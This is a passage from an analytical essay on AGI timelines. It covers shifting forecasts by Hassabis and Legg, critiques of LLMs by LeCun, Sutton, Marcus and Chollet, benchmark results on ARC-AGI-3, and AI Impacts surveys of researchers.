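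Hassabis's forecasts first moved later, then earlier. In January 2025 he expected AGI in three to five years, between 2028 and 2030 (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). That June he said there was perhaps a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years, according to Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. Both times he defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities.

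At Davos, Demis Hassabis again said AGI was five to ten years away (2031 to 2036), and he expanded his standard for AGI to include physical intelligence like that of athletes. In February he said "maybe in the next five to eight years", according to CEOInterviews' *Demis Hassabis on AGI*.

In a conversation at Stanford in May, published by McDowell (2026), Demis Hassabis predicted that AGI would arrive in 2030, plus or minus a year. He described AGI there only as the "next version of really general artificial intelligence". In August he gave up day-to-day management of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He wrote at the time that AGI felt "close at hand" (ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026)).

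In October Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that AGI was two to three years away, in 2028 or 2029, and that he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He again defined AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). The magazine gave his earlier estimate as three to five years, and Kanchwala noted that other outlets had reported longer ones. The magazine may have meant his May forecast, since 2029 to 2031 is three to five years from 2026.

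The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of LLMs, accused Hassabis of contradicting himself. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) compared the Davos and Stanford forecasts and agreed with the more cautious one. He shares the definition Hassabis gave at Davos, and thinks the gaps Hassabis described there rule out AGI this decade.

Hassabis can change his forecast on new evidence without contradicting himself, and he gave some evidence at Stanford. He said that agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) and their use of tools had become genuinely useful in people's work that year, and that several things he had expected later were coming together. This is a reason to expect AGI sooner, but agents that are good at office work do not show progress on the gaps he stressed at Davos, where he said that systems were "nowhere near" the creativity of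 Einstein or Picasso and still "way off" in robotics. Between the two forecasts, he had also told Y Combinator that the main items on his list were still unsolved.

Hassabis may have come to believe that researchers will work through the list faster, or he may have seen unpublished results at Google. He may instead have had an easier standard in mind at Stanford, where he described AGI more loosely, but in October he returned to the full definition and the Einstein test. Tom's Guide also reports that he acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology seriously. Changed evidence therefore addresses only part of Marcus's charge, because it explains why Hassabis expects faster progress but not why he expects the hardest parts of his own definition to be met so soon.

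### Legg's forecast

Legg kept the same forecast for about fifteen years. On his blog in 2011 he gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028, and he repeated the figure in 2023, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. He had reasoned that computing power and the world's data would grow exponentially for decades, and that methods such as deep learning (training large neural networks) could make use of them. He added that he would not be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2028.

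In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, and thought it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In November he raised the figure to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. The outlet wrote only "AGI", but he was presumably updating his forecast for minimal AGI.

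If a forecaster keeps the same odds for the same date, the implied chance per year rises as the date approaches. Suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year, given that it hasn't arrived already, and that "by 2028" means by the end of that year. Legg's 50% then implied a chance of about 4% a year in late 2011 and about 26% a year by September 2026. His new estimate of 65% implies about 40% a year. Legg had therefore become much more optimistic about AGI arriving soon long before he raised his estimate.

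Inc. Russia links the November change to a run of scientific results but quotes no reasons from Legg. The best known of these results is the Anthropic mathematician's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The original version was more than 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. By 27 November, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of independent technical checks, and the main ones succeeded. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not officially recognised the problem as solved at that point. Physicists had also used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new approach to quantising gravity and a new way of describing the Standard Model of particle physics on a lattice, both of which need further work.

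These results are better evidence for full AGI than for minimal AGI, since a system that can prove the Riemann Hypothesis may still make ordinary mistakes. They also don't clearly meet Hassabis's standard for creativity, since at Davos he distinguished between solving a conjecture and coming up with an important new one. The work on gravity comes closer, but a physicist worked on it with the model, and other physicists are still debating the theory.

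### Sutskever, Karpathy and Patel

Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known argument that more research is needed in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling, he said, because it was a low-risk way to spend money. But he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform models' abilities, and concluded that the field was back in an age of research, now with very large computers.

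Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about ten hours. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, because developers collect every problem they can find and train models on them all. That would explain why a model can score highly on tests yet introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

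Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a human was five to twenty years away. He said he had ideas about how to build one but could not discuss them freely, so outsiders can't judge whether he has a method or only a good description of what is missing. Soon after the interview, he clarified in a post that scaling would keep producing improvements but that something important would still be missing.

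Karpathy, who once led the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, told Patel in October 2025 that useful general agents were about a decade away. He said they still needed, among other things, continual learning, better multimodal ability (handling images and sound as well as text), reliable computer use and greater overall intelligence. He thought these problems were difficult but solvable, and based his estimate on intuition from about fifteen years in the field. He had learned from self-driving cars that a good demonstration can come many years before a dependable product, because each step in reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before.

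Part of Karpathy's assessment soon went out of date. In February 2026 he wrote that programming agents had basically not worked before December and had basically worked since. His view of one important use had changed in two months, which is a reason to be less sure of a ten-year estimate based on similar impressions. However, better programming agents do not settle the question of continual learning.

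Patel's own argument concerns learning on the job. In a June 2025 essay he asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students who have never touched the instrument, each of whom gets one attempt. After each failure, the teacher writes notes for the next student. Patel thinks no set of notes would be good enough, and that giving written feedback to a model with fixed weights is similar. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

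In December 2025 Patel added an argument based on companies' spending on training environments, which taught models particular skills such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. If a system that learns like a person were close, he reasoned, this spending would be largely wasted, since the system could learn those skills on the job. Brockman describes the same kind of training as successfully closing a gap. Patel's inference is weaker than it looks, because a company might want to sell a better spreadsheet agent this year even if it expected a general learner in three years. Patel expected a first version of continual learning in 2026 and thought reaching human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

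### Dating a discovery that nobody has made

Hassabis has described how hard it is for developers to tell how close they are to a breakthrough. In DeepMind's early days, he said at Stanford, the company tried to build a system that could learn to play Pong from the pixels on the screen. For what felt to him like six months, it did not win a single point. Money was running out, and he wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then the system won a point, and before long it was winning whole games.

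Forecasters can still look at how often past discoveries came. Hassabis has claimed that Google's laboratories made about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry in the past fifteen years or so, and said he would back them to make any that are missing (Versolexis). Some gaps have closed quickly. In early 2024 Legg said that models still lacked deliberate thinking, in which a system plans, criticises its plan and tries again (ITPro Today, *DeepMind Co-founder*, 2024). OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September.

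But the general rate of discovery is a poor guide to when a particular discovery will arrive. Hassabis said at Stanford that the success of transformers with language was probably the only scientific surprise he had had in fifteen years. The transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, came from Google. Counting past breakthroughs also leaves out the problems that stayed unsolved. For example, researchers have known since at least 1989 that neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, and they still have no general solution.

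How soon AGI could arrive depends heavily on how many discoveries are missing. Suppose, for illustration, that breakthroughs of the right kind arrive at random, once every three years on average. If AGI needs one more, the chance of getting it within three years is about 63% (1 − e⁻¹). If it needs two, the chance of getting both in that time is about 26% (1 − 2e⁻¹). Developers would still need time after that to make the discoveries work in a full-sized system.

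A second reason for optimism is that many groups are trying at once. If ten laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of success in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they were all trying nearly the same thing, that chance would be much closer to 10%. Sutskever told Patel that scaling had left the field with more companies than ideas, which suggests the attempts are far from independent. Senior researchers also carry ideas between companies. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper left it for Anthropic, ETV Bharat reported. Such moves help discoveries spread, but they may also make the laboratories more alike. Other departures create new attempts. Jeff Dean and three other prominent Google engineers left in August to found Discovery Loop, which will work on breakthroughs in machine learning, according to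 Business Standard's *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*.

Partial results are probably the best guide. Hassabis said at Stanford that once researchers have a foothold they can usually improve on it, as they did with Pong. His strongest example is protein folding, where most people thought that enough data and suitable algorithms were ten or twenty years away. DeepMind started work on AlphaFold in 2016 and succeeded within about four years. But protein folding had a clear objective and about 150,000 known structures to learn from. Learning on the job often has no such objective, and AlphaZero's success in games may be progress on a different, easier problem. A partial result can also leave the hardest part untouched. Long-term reasoning was still on Hassabis's list two years after the first reasoning models.

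Some researchers hope that AI systems will make the missing discoveries themselves, which would make past rates of discovery a poor guide to future ones. Unless that happens, these arguments support a wide range of dates, such as Sutskever's five to twenty years, better than a range of two to three years.

Hassabis's short forecast makes more sense given his even odds that AGI needs no new idea. If breakthroughs come at the same illustrative rate of one every three years, and AGI has a 50% chance of needing none, a 25% chance of needing one and a 25% chance of needing two, the chance of having every necessary discovery within three years is about 72%. Of those 72 percentage points, 50 come from the possibility that developers already have the method.

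## The view that present methods will not lead to AGI

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Gary Marcus and François Chollet have each argued that AGI needs a new idea, and each has said what that idea is. LeCun led AI research at Meta until he left in 2025, Sutton helped create reinforcement learning, and Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, which builds tests of general ability. Most researchers who answered a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough to reach AGI. Hassabis gives even odds that no new idea is needed.

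The four critics base their arguments on what they think LLMs lack, because progress has not visibly halted. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 survey of the alternatives, found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. But all four critics have made claims specific enough to compare with later results.

### LeCun: predicting the world instead of text

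LeCun's main objection concerns how an LLM handles uncertainty. The model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text, which it can do because its vocabulary is fairly short, perhaps 100,000 fragments. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Even a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible versions.

A network could predict a single image instead, but it would tend to produce a blur. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the two outcomes, which shows two half-faded balls. Much of the detail in a real scene, such as how each leaf on a tree moves, is unpredictable and useless for deciding what to do. LeCun concludes that a system should predict an abstract description of what comes next, without such details.

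In 2022 he proposed a design for this, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One encoder turns what the system has observed, x, into a list of numbers, s(x), and a second encoder turns what happens next, y, into s(y). A predictor then estimates s(y) from s(x) and any action the system took. Training reduces the squared distance between the prediction and s(y), so the network never has to generate the image.

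If both encoders gave the same numbers for every scene, the training error would be zero, but the network would have learned nothing. Designers can prevent this by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, or by penalising descriptions that vary too little.

A trained predictor can serve as a world model, which represents how the world changes and how actions affect it. To plan, the system encodes a picture of its goal, tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor, and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first action, observes the result and repeats the search. In 2025 Meta researchers trained one such model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it picked up and moved objects in laboratories that were not in the training data. Although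 the method is still far from being able to run a kitchen, it has been shown to work on a limited set of cases, which is the second of the four steps described earlier.

LeCun has also argued that errors in generated text accumulate from token to token, as in the earlier example of a 100-step job. Defenders reply that the errors are not independent, since a reasoning model can notice a mistake and go back. A program that checks the output helps even more. LeCun's arithmetic may be right about unaided generation, but it matters much less when such a program catches the mistakes. Without a checker, a generator with a constant, non-negligible error rate could not have written the claimed Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

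LeCun's best-known failed prediction dates from January 2022, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no amount of text would teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering that question correctly within about a year. LeCun responds to such successes by arguing that describing the physical world in words takes much less understanding than acting in it, and that no household robot yet learns chores as a person does. The distinction is reasonable, but his original claim about what text could teach was wrong.

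Developers can also turn images and sound into tokens, and modern video generators avoid the blur by generating one plausible future instead of averaging them all. So discrete symbols are less of a barrier than LeCun suggests. His remaining claim is that a system which has to generate every detail will waste most of its capacity on things a planner doesn't need, and robots are the natural place to test this.

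### Sutton and Javed: learning that never stops

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that the phrase "continual learning" is odd because all learning is continual, and that people think otherwise only because of recent fashion.

Their argument starts from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, not least because it contains other agents. An agent can therefore store only an approximation of the world. The best approximation depends on where the agent is and what it is doing, so the agent should keep revising the one it has. An agent with fixed weights will fit its circumstances less and less well.

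A learner with limited memory can benefit from continual updating even if the world's rules never change. Suppose that every winter day is 0°C, every summer day is 20°C, and the learner can store only one number. Its best fixed prediction is 10°C, which is wrong by ten degrees every day. If it instead stores each day's temperature and predicts the same for the next day, it is wrong only twice a year. Updating helps because the learner doesn't have enough memory to store both temperatures and the dates when the seasons change.

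Amodei would presumably answer that a longer context could hold the calendar while the model's weights stay fixed. Sutton and Javed would reply that the world will always be larger than the context. They call synthetic data, which is training material produced by models or simulators, "a big mistake" for the same reason, because a simulator is also smaller than the world. Their objection matters most where fresh human text is running short, and less in mathematics or board games, which are fully defined by rules that a computer can reproduce exactly.

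In Sutton's judgement, LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. In a September 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that intelligence is about understanding your world, whereas LLMs mimic people. When Patel, the host, raised the models' success in mathematics, Sutton answered that working out the consequences of assumptions is different from learning how the physical world behaves. The proofs of 2026 are therefore unlikely to change his mind.

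These views are consistent with Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which many believers in scaling treat as authoritative. The essay argued that general methods which exploit more computation beat methods built on human knowledge, and LLMs depend on a finite stock of human writing. The trade magazine R&D World, however, says Sutton has reversed course.

#### Continual backpropagation

Sutton's group has a partial remedy for networks that stop learning. Developers normally train a network by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. The weights start out random, which gives the network a variety of units to build on. If training moves on to one new task after another, the network loses this variety as some units stop responding to anything and others become copies of each other.

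Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers would manage. They published the work in *Nature* in 2024, along with a modified procedure called continual backpropagation. For each hidden unit, it keeps a running score of usefulness:

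u ← ηu + (1 − η) · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output, Σ|w| is the total size of its outgoing weights, and η, a number just below 1, sets how slowly the score changes. A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or its outgoing weights are small. The procedure regularly picks a tiny fraction of the lowest-scoring units, gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. New units get a grace period before they can be replaced. With 1,000 eligible units in a layer and a replacement rate of one in 10,000 per update, the procedure replaces one unit every ten updates.

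This procedure addresses loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new things. Catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning erases old skills, is a different problem. Sutton says the ideas behind the algorithm make forgetting "totally curable" as well, but the experiment above is evidence only about plasticity, and its networks were tiny compared with an LLM. Oak Lab aims to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses.

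The fuller plan is Sutton's OaK architecture, which so far is mostly a design. According to *The OaK Architecture* (Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, 2025), every component learns continually, and each weight has its own learning rate, which the system also learns. The agent creates abstractions in five steps. It constructs a feature of its situation, sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about, learns a way of behaving that does so, learns a model of what that behaviour leads to, and plans with the model. A kitchen robot might notice that doors can be open or shut, practise opening them, learn what usually lies behind them, and then plan in terms of doors instead of motor movements.

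Sutton expects LLMs to fail at two things, which Patel's reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast website summarises as learning on the job and, for a model trained on data from 1900, coming up with relativity. Amodei and Hassabis both say that learning on the job is unsolved, and no system is known to have come up with relativity in this way. Patel nevertheless thinks Sutton draws too sharp a line. He argues that imitating people gives a model a starting point from which RL can learn what is true, and that some later form of fine-tuning during use might reproduce continual learning. Developers already do a good deal of RL, so imitation is only the first stage of training. But RL also ends when the weights are frozen, so Sutton's main complaint still applies.

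### Marcus: imitation is not reasoning

Marcus thinks that LLMs are "deeply flawed imitators" and that people mistake their fluency for understanding. In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society, which R&D World reported, he said that such systems often fail on material unlike their training data, a weakness he first wrote about in 1998. He gave examples of image systems that mislabel the parts of an elephant or draw five hands when asked for three.

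Marcus usually illustrates the difference between imitating and reasoning with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The same short rule solves the puzzle for any number of discs, but the shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so four discs need 15 moves and ten need 1,023. In 2025 Apple researchers found that reasoning models solved small towers but failed completely on larger ones, which suggested to Marcus that the models had never learned the rule.

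Marcus therefore wants neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs that manipulate explicit rules and facts. The network recognises patterns and the symbolic part plans and reasons. His article *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites a 2026 study from Tufts University of robots that moved blocks in a version of the Tower of Hanoi. A hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded on 95% of three-block trials, against 34% for the best of the robot models that extend LLMs to vision and action. On an unseen four-block version, the hybrid succeeded on 78% of trials and the other models on none. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. But the Tower of Hanoi has fixed rules and a clear goal, so a planner should do well at it, and the result is much weaker evidence about tasks such as editing a video or advising a client.

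Defenders of LLMs point out that a model can write a short program to solve the puzzle and run it. Marcus accepts that this works, but says it supports his own view. His 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* argues that a model that calls a code interpreter is already a neurosymbolic system, even if its maker doesn't call it one.

Marcus (2026) responded to GPT-6 Astra in much the same way. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written the day the model was released, he called it a genuine advance and said it was "extraordinarily" vindicating to see an OpenAI product build symbolic world models. He was referring to its performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The model kept notes in a compact code it had invented, recording where objects were, which controls moved them and in what order to act. Marcus said the key question was how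 robust this ability is, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

Astra's notes support Marcus's claim that good reasoning about an unfamiliar situation uses something like symbols and rules. They count against his other claim, that developers must build a separate symbolic part, because in the basic version of the test the model produced the notation itself, without a code interpreter. OpenAI has not explained how Astra works, as Marcus complains, so a hidden symbolic component is possible. If it has none, it seems that a network trained on text can learn to write symbols for its own use, as many of his opponents expected.

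His argument that the gains from scaling have faded is weaker than it was. In the lecture he cited two disappointing models from 2025, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Many users found GPT-5 underwhelming, as he had predicted, but OpenAI's base models began improving quickly again from GPT-5.3 onward. His doubts about reliability are more specific, and he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have agreed on a list of tasks to test them.

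LeCun and Marcus argued bitterly for years, but they now agree that AI needs world models. When LeCun joined a company working on reasoning and world models in January 2026, Marcus interpreted the move as a complete reversal in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*. But LeCun's JEPA uses descriptions that are learned lists of numbers, not symbols that a person could read, and the two men still disagree about which kind of description a world model should use.

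### Chollet: skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet separates skill from intelligence. According to The Decoder, he compares skill to driving on an existing network of roads and intelligence to building roads to new places. Sutskever's two programming students end up with nearly the same skill, but the one who needed only 100 hours of practice is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A developer can give a model skill by training it on enough data, so Chollet considers high scores on familiar tasks weak evidence of intelligence.

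His alternative is program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that reproduces a few examples and then applies it to new cases. The search is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 100 basic operations, there are 10²⁰ programs ten steps long. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) proposed using a neural network to guide the search. If the network could narrow each step to three plausible operations, only 59,049 programs would remain.

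They wrote in October 2024 that deep learning was not enough to beat the first ARC-AGI test, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Earlier that year, Chollet had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years because it ended open publication of frontier research and drew attention and money away from everything except LLMs. Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted the remark again in October 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, but Chollet made it when the best GPT model scored about 5% on the test.

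That changed in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computation. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet called this a surprising and important jump, showing an ability to adapt to new tasks that no GPT model had shown before. He said that all intuition about AI would need updating. He also guessed that o3 worked by searching through possible chains of reasoning, a kind of program search that uses sentences instead of code. If so, his forecast about deep learning alone still held, but OpenAI, which he had accused of holding back the field, had found the missing part within two months of his saying it was needed.

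Chollet then narrowed his criticism. In his NeurIPS talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining had plateaued on true generalisation. This leaves room for progress by other means, including reasoning and RL. In a February 2026 post, included in a Hacker News discussion involving the user intenex, he predicted that AI would beat his next test, ARC-AGI-3, in about a year, and warned that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted it directly. Astra nearly completed it in September, at least with OpenAI's own way of managing context.

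Astra also disproved a more important prediction. ARC Prize writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI systems to work out a new game, even after the systems could finish the games. It had tested about 500 members of the public to set the human standard. Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Learning efficiently from little experience is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, so this result was serious evidence against his earlier view of LLMs.

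ARC Prize, whose post Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. The organisation's next tests may cover open-ended invention and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Critics could call this moving the goalposts, but ARC Prize can answer that it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. By that reasoning, though, LLMs' failures on the earlier tests did not show that they couldn't lead to AGI.

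The result is less of a problem for the other critics. The games are played on a grid and have no randomness, so the result hardly weakens LeCun's argument, which is about continuous, noisy environments. It doesn't weaken Sutton's argument either, because Astra recorded what it learned in each game in notes and stored reasoning while its weights stayed fixed.

### What counts as an LLM

Several of these disputes depend on what counts as an LLM. In the strictest sense, the term means a network trained only to predict text, and the critics may well be right that such a network will never become an AGI. But no leading company now relies on a network trained only this way. Developers add RL, long reasoning, search over many attempts, code interpreters, proof checkers and memory, and they consider all of these part of the same approach.

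The additions make a large difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's minimal harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7% in the second harness, well above its best score in the first. Another model, Claude Opus 5, scored 30.2% before Nvidia built a harness with which it cleared every level. TNW concludes that the high score belonged to an assembled system.

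In a further trial, Astra had a sandbox for running code and wrote its own tools for each game. For one maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and checked the predictions against what it saw. This is very close to the division of labour that Marcus and Chollet recommend, in which a network proposes programs and a computer executes them exactly, except that the model wrote the symbolic part when it needed one instead of relying on a human to design it in advance.

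A definition of "LLM" can also be too broad. If every system that contains a language model counts as an LLM, then a robot that plans with JEPA and uses an LLM only to talk would count as a success for LLMs. Brockman's claim that text models will "go to AGI" would then be almost impossible to refute.

Whether developers know how to build AGI depends more on whether the missing part exists than on whether the finished product is called an LLM. Even if Marcus is right about symbols, his point doesn't stop the companies, because code interpreters already exist and connecting one to a model is an engineering task. But nobody has shown a network the size of an LLM that learns for years on the job without losing old skills. If AGI needs one, the developers don't yet have the method. Sutton's objection is therefore harder to meet by adding parts around the model than Marcus's or Chollet's.

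### Another architecture and a distant date

The four critics don't all say that AGI is far away. AGI could need another architecture and still be close, if that architecture is close too. Marcus does think AGI is far away, and has ruled it out for this decade. He has also suggested that AGI may be the wrong goal for now, and prefers specialised systems such as AlphaFold.

Other critics of present methods are more hopeful that the limits can be overcome. At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that something better would replace the current LLM approach within about three to five years. Sutton thinks the problem of forgetting can be solved. Chollet said in 2025 that he had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to adapt to tasks they had not seen. Karpathy's estimate was longer, at ten years, even though it did not depend on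 abandoning LLMs.

Someone can reject the companies' claim to know how to build AGI and still think it could be close. Suppose they give present methods a 10% chance of producing AGI within ten years, and think that, if those methods fail, some other approach has a 40% chance of doing so in the same period. The total chance of AGI within ten years is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40, or 46%.

The second figure is harder to defend. None of the alternatives has yet matched LLMs across a comparable range of work, and investors' willingness to spend billions on these alternatives shows only that they believe in them. Developers of a new architecture could at least use the data centres built for LLMs and have LLMs write much of the code. Chollet complained in 2024 that LLMs were depriving other ideas of money and people, but that has also become less true as researchers leave the large companies to pursue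 those ideas.

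## How far expert opinion has moved

Hassabis and Legg both became more confident in late 2026 that AGI is near. But they founded the same company, and we can't infer from their change of mind what AI researchers in general believe. Measuring a shift in expert opinion requires asking similar people the same question at different times. Few surveys and forecasting groups do this, and their results don't all move in the same direction.

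### People who publish AI research

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series of surveys, questioning authors of AI papers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated almost all the 2016 questions. AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and about 700 took part. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* kept nearly the same questions, but AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part.

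The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that are better and cheaper than people at every task. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption, and AI Impacts combines their answers to estimate the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing. A separate question is about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

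| When researchers answered | HLMI, 50% chance by | All occupations automatable, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI dates and the 2098 figure come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the newest survey. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the older dates for full automation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They also report that the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which would put the 2022 date at 2060.

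Between 2016 and December 2024, researchers moved their forecast date for HLMI 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. HLMI was 45 years away by the first forecast and 18 years away by the last. Most of the change, 12 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two. The date had moved two years earlier in the previous six years, and it moved five years earlier in the fourteen months after the 2023 survey.

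AI Impacts published the newest survey answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024. That was a few weeks before Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and about a year before programming agents, in Karpathy's judgement, basically began to work. The surveys show a large shift in researchers' views up to the end of 2024, but can't show whether those views have changed since.

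People can also give a distant date for even odds and still think AGI might come soon. In the 2023 survey, respondents as a group gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts noted that individuals disagreed a great deal.

#### Tasks and occupations

The two columns of dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than HLMI, yet respondents in December 2024 put it 56 years later. The gap was 105 years in the 2022 survey and 69 in the 2023 survey. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording may explain part of it.

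Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as ability. That would explain a delay, but AI Impacts asked when occupations would become automatable, not when employers would automate them. Respondents may think of abstract ability when they read "task", and of a particular nurse or plumber when they read "occupation". A researcher could quote either 2042 or 2098 from the same survey as "what AI experts think".

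The wording of a question affects forecasts even when the definition of HLMI stays the same. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which HLMI has a given probability, and asks others for the probability of HLMI by a given year. Someone who answers "2050" when asked for even odds should answer "50%" when asked about 2050, but people asked for probabilities tend to imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such differences in framing at 10 to 15 years, about as large as the whole fall between 2022 and 2023. That fall is still real, because AI Impacts used both forms of the question each time. But dates from two different surveys can easily differ by ten years even if nobody has changed their mind.

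The published date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst must fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 90%, 60%, 55%, 10% and 5%. The mean is 44%, which puts the date for a 50% chance after 2045, but the median is 55%, which puts it before.

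#### Who replied

For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate doesn't always bias a survey, and in 2023 most of the groups that AI Impacts compared had replied at similar rates. However, people who reply may have different opinions from those who don't, even if their jobs and countries are similar. For example, if 40% of all the researchers expected HLMI by 2042, and 12.5% of that group replied compared with 8.3% of the others, that group would make up half of the sample.

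Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts survey, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences and journals where AI Impacts finds its respondents. If these people expect AGI sooner than academics do, including too few of them makes the survey's forecast for AGI later. It would also make the forecast appear to have moved less than it should have, since more of them have dropped out of the pool in recent years.

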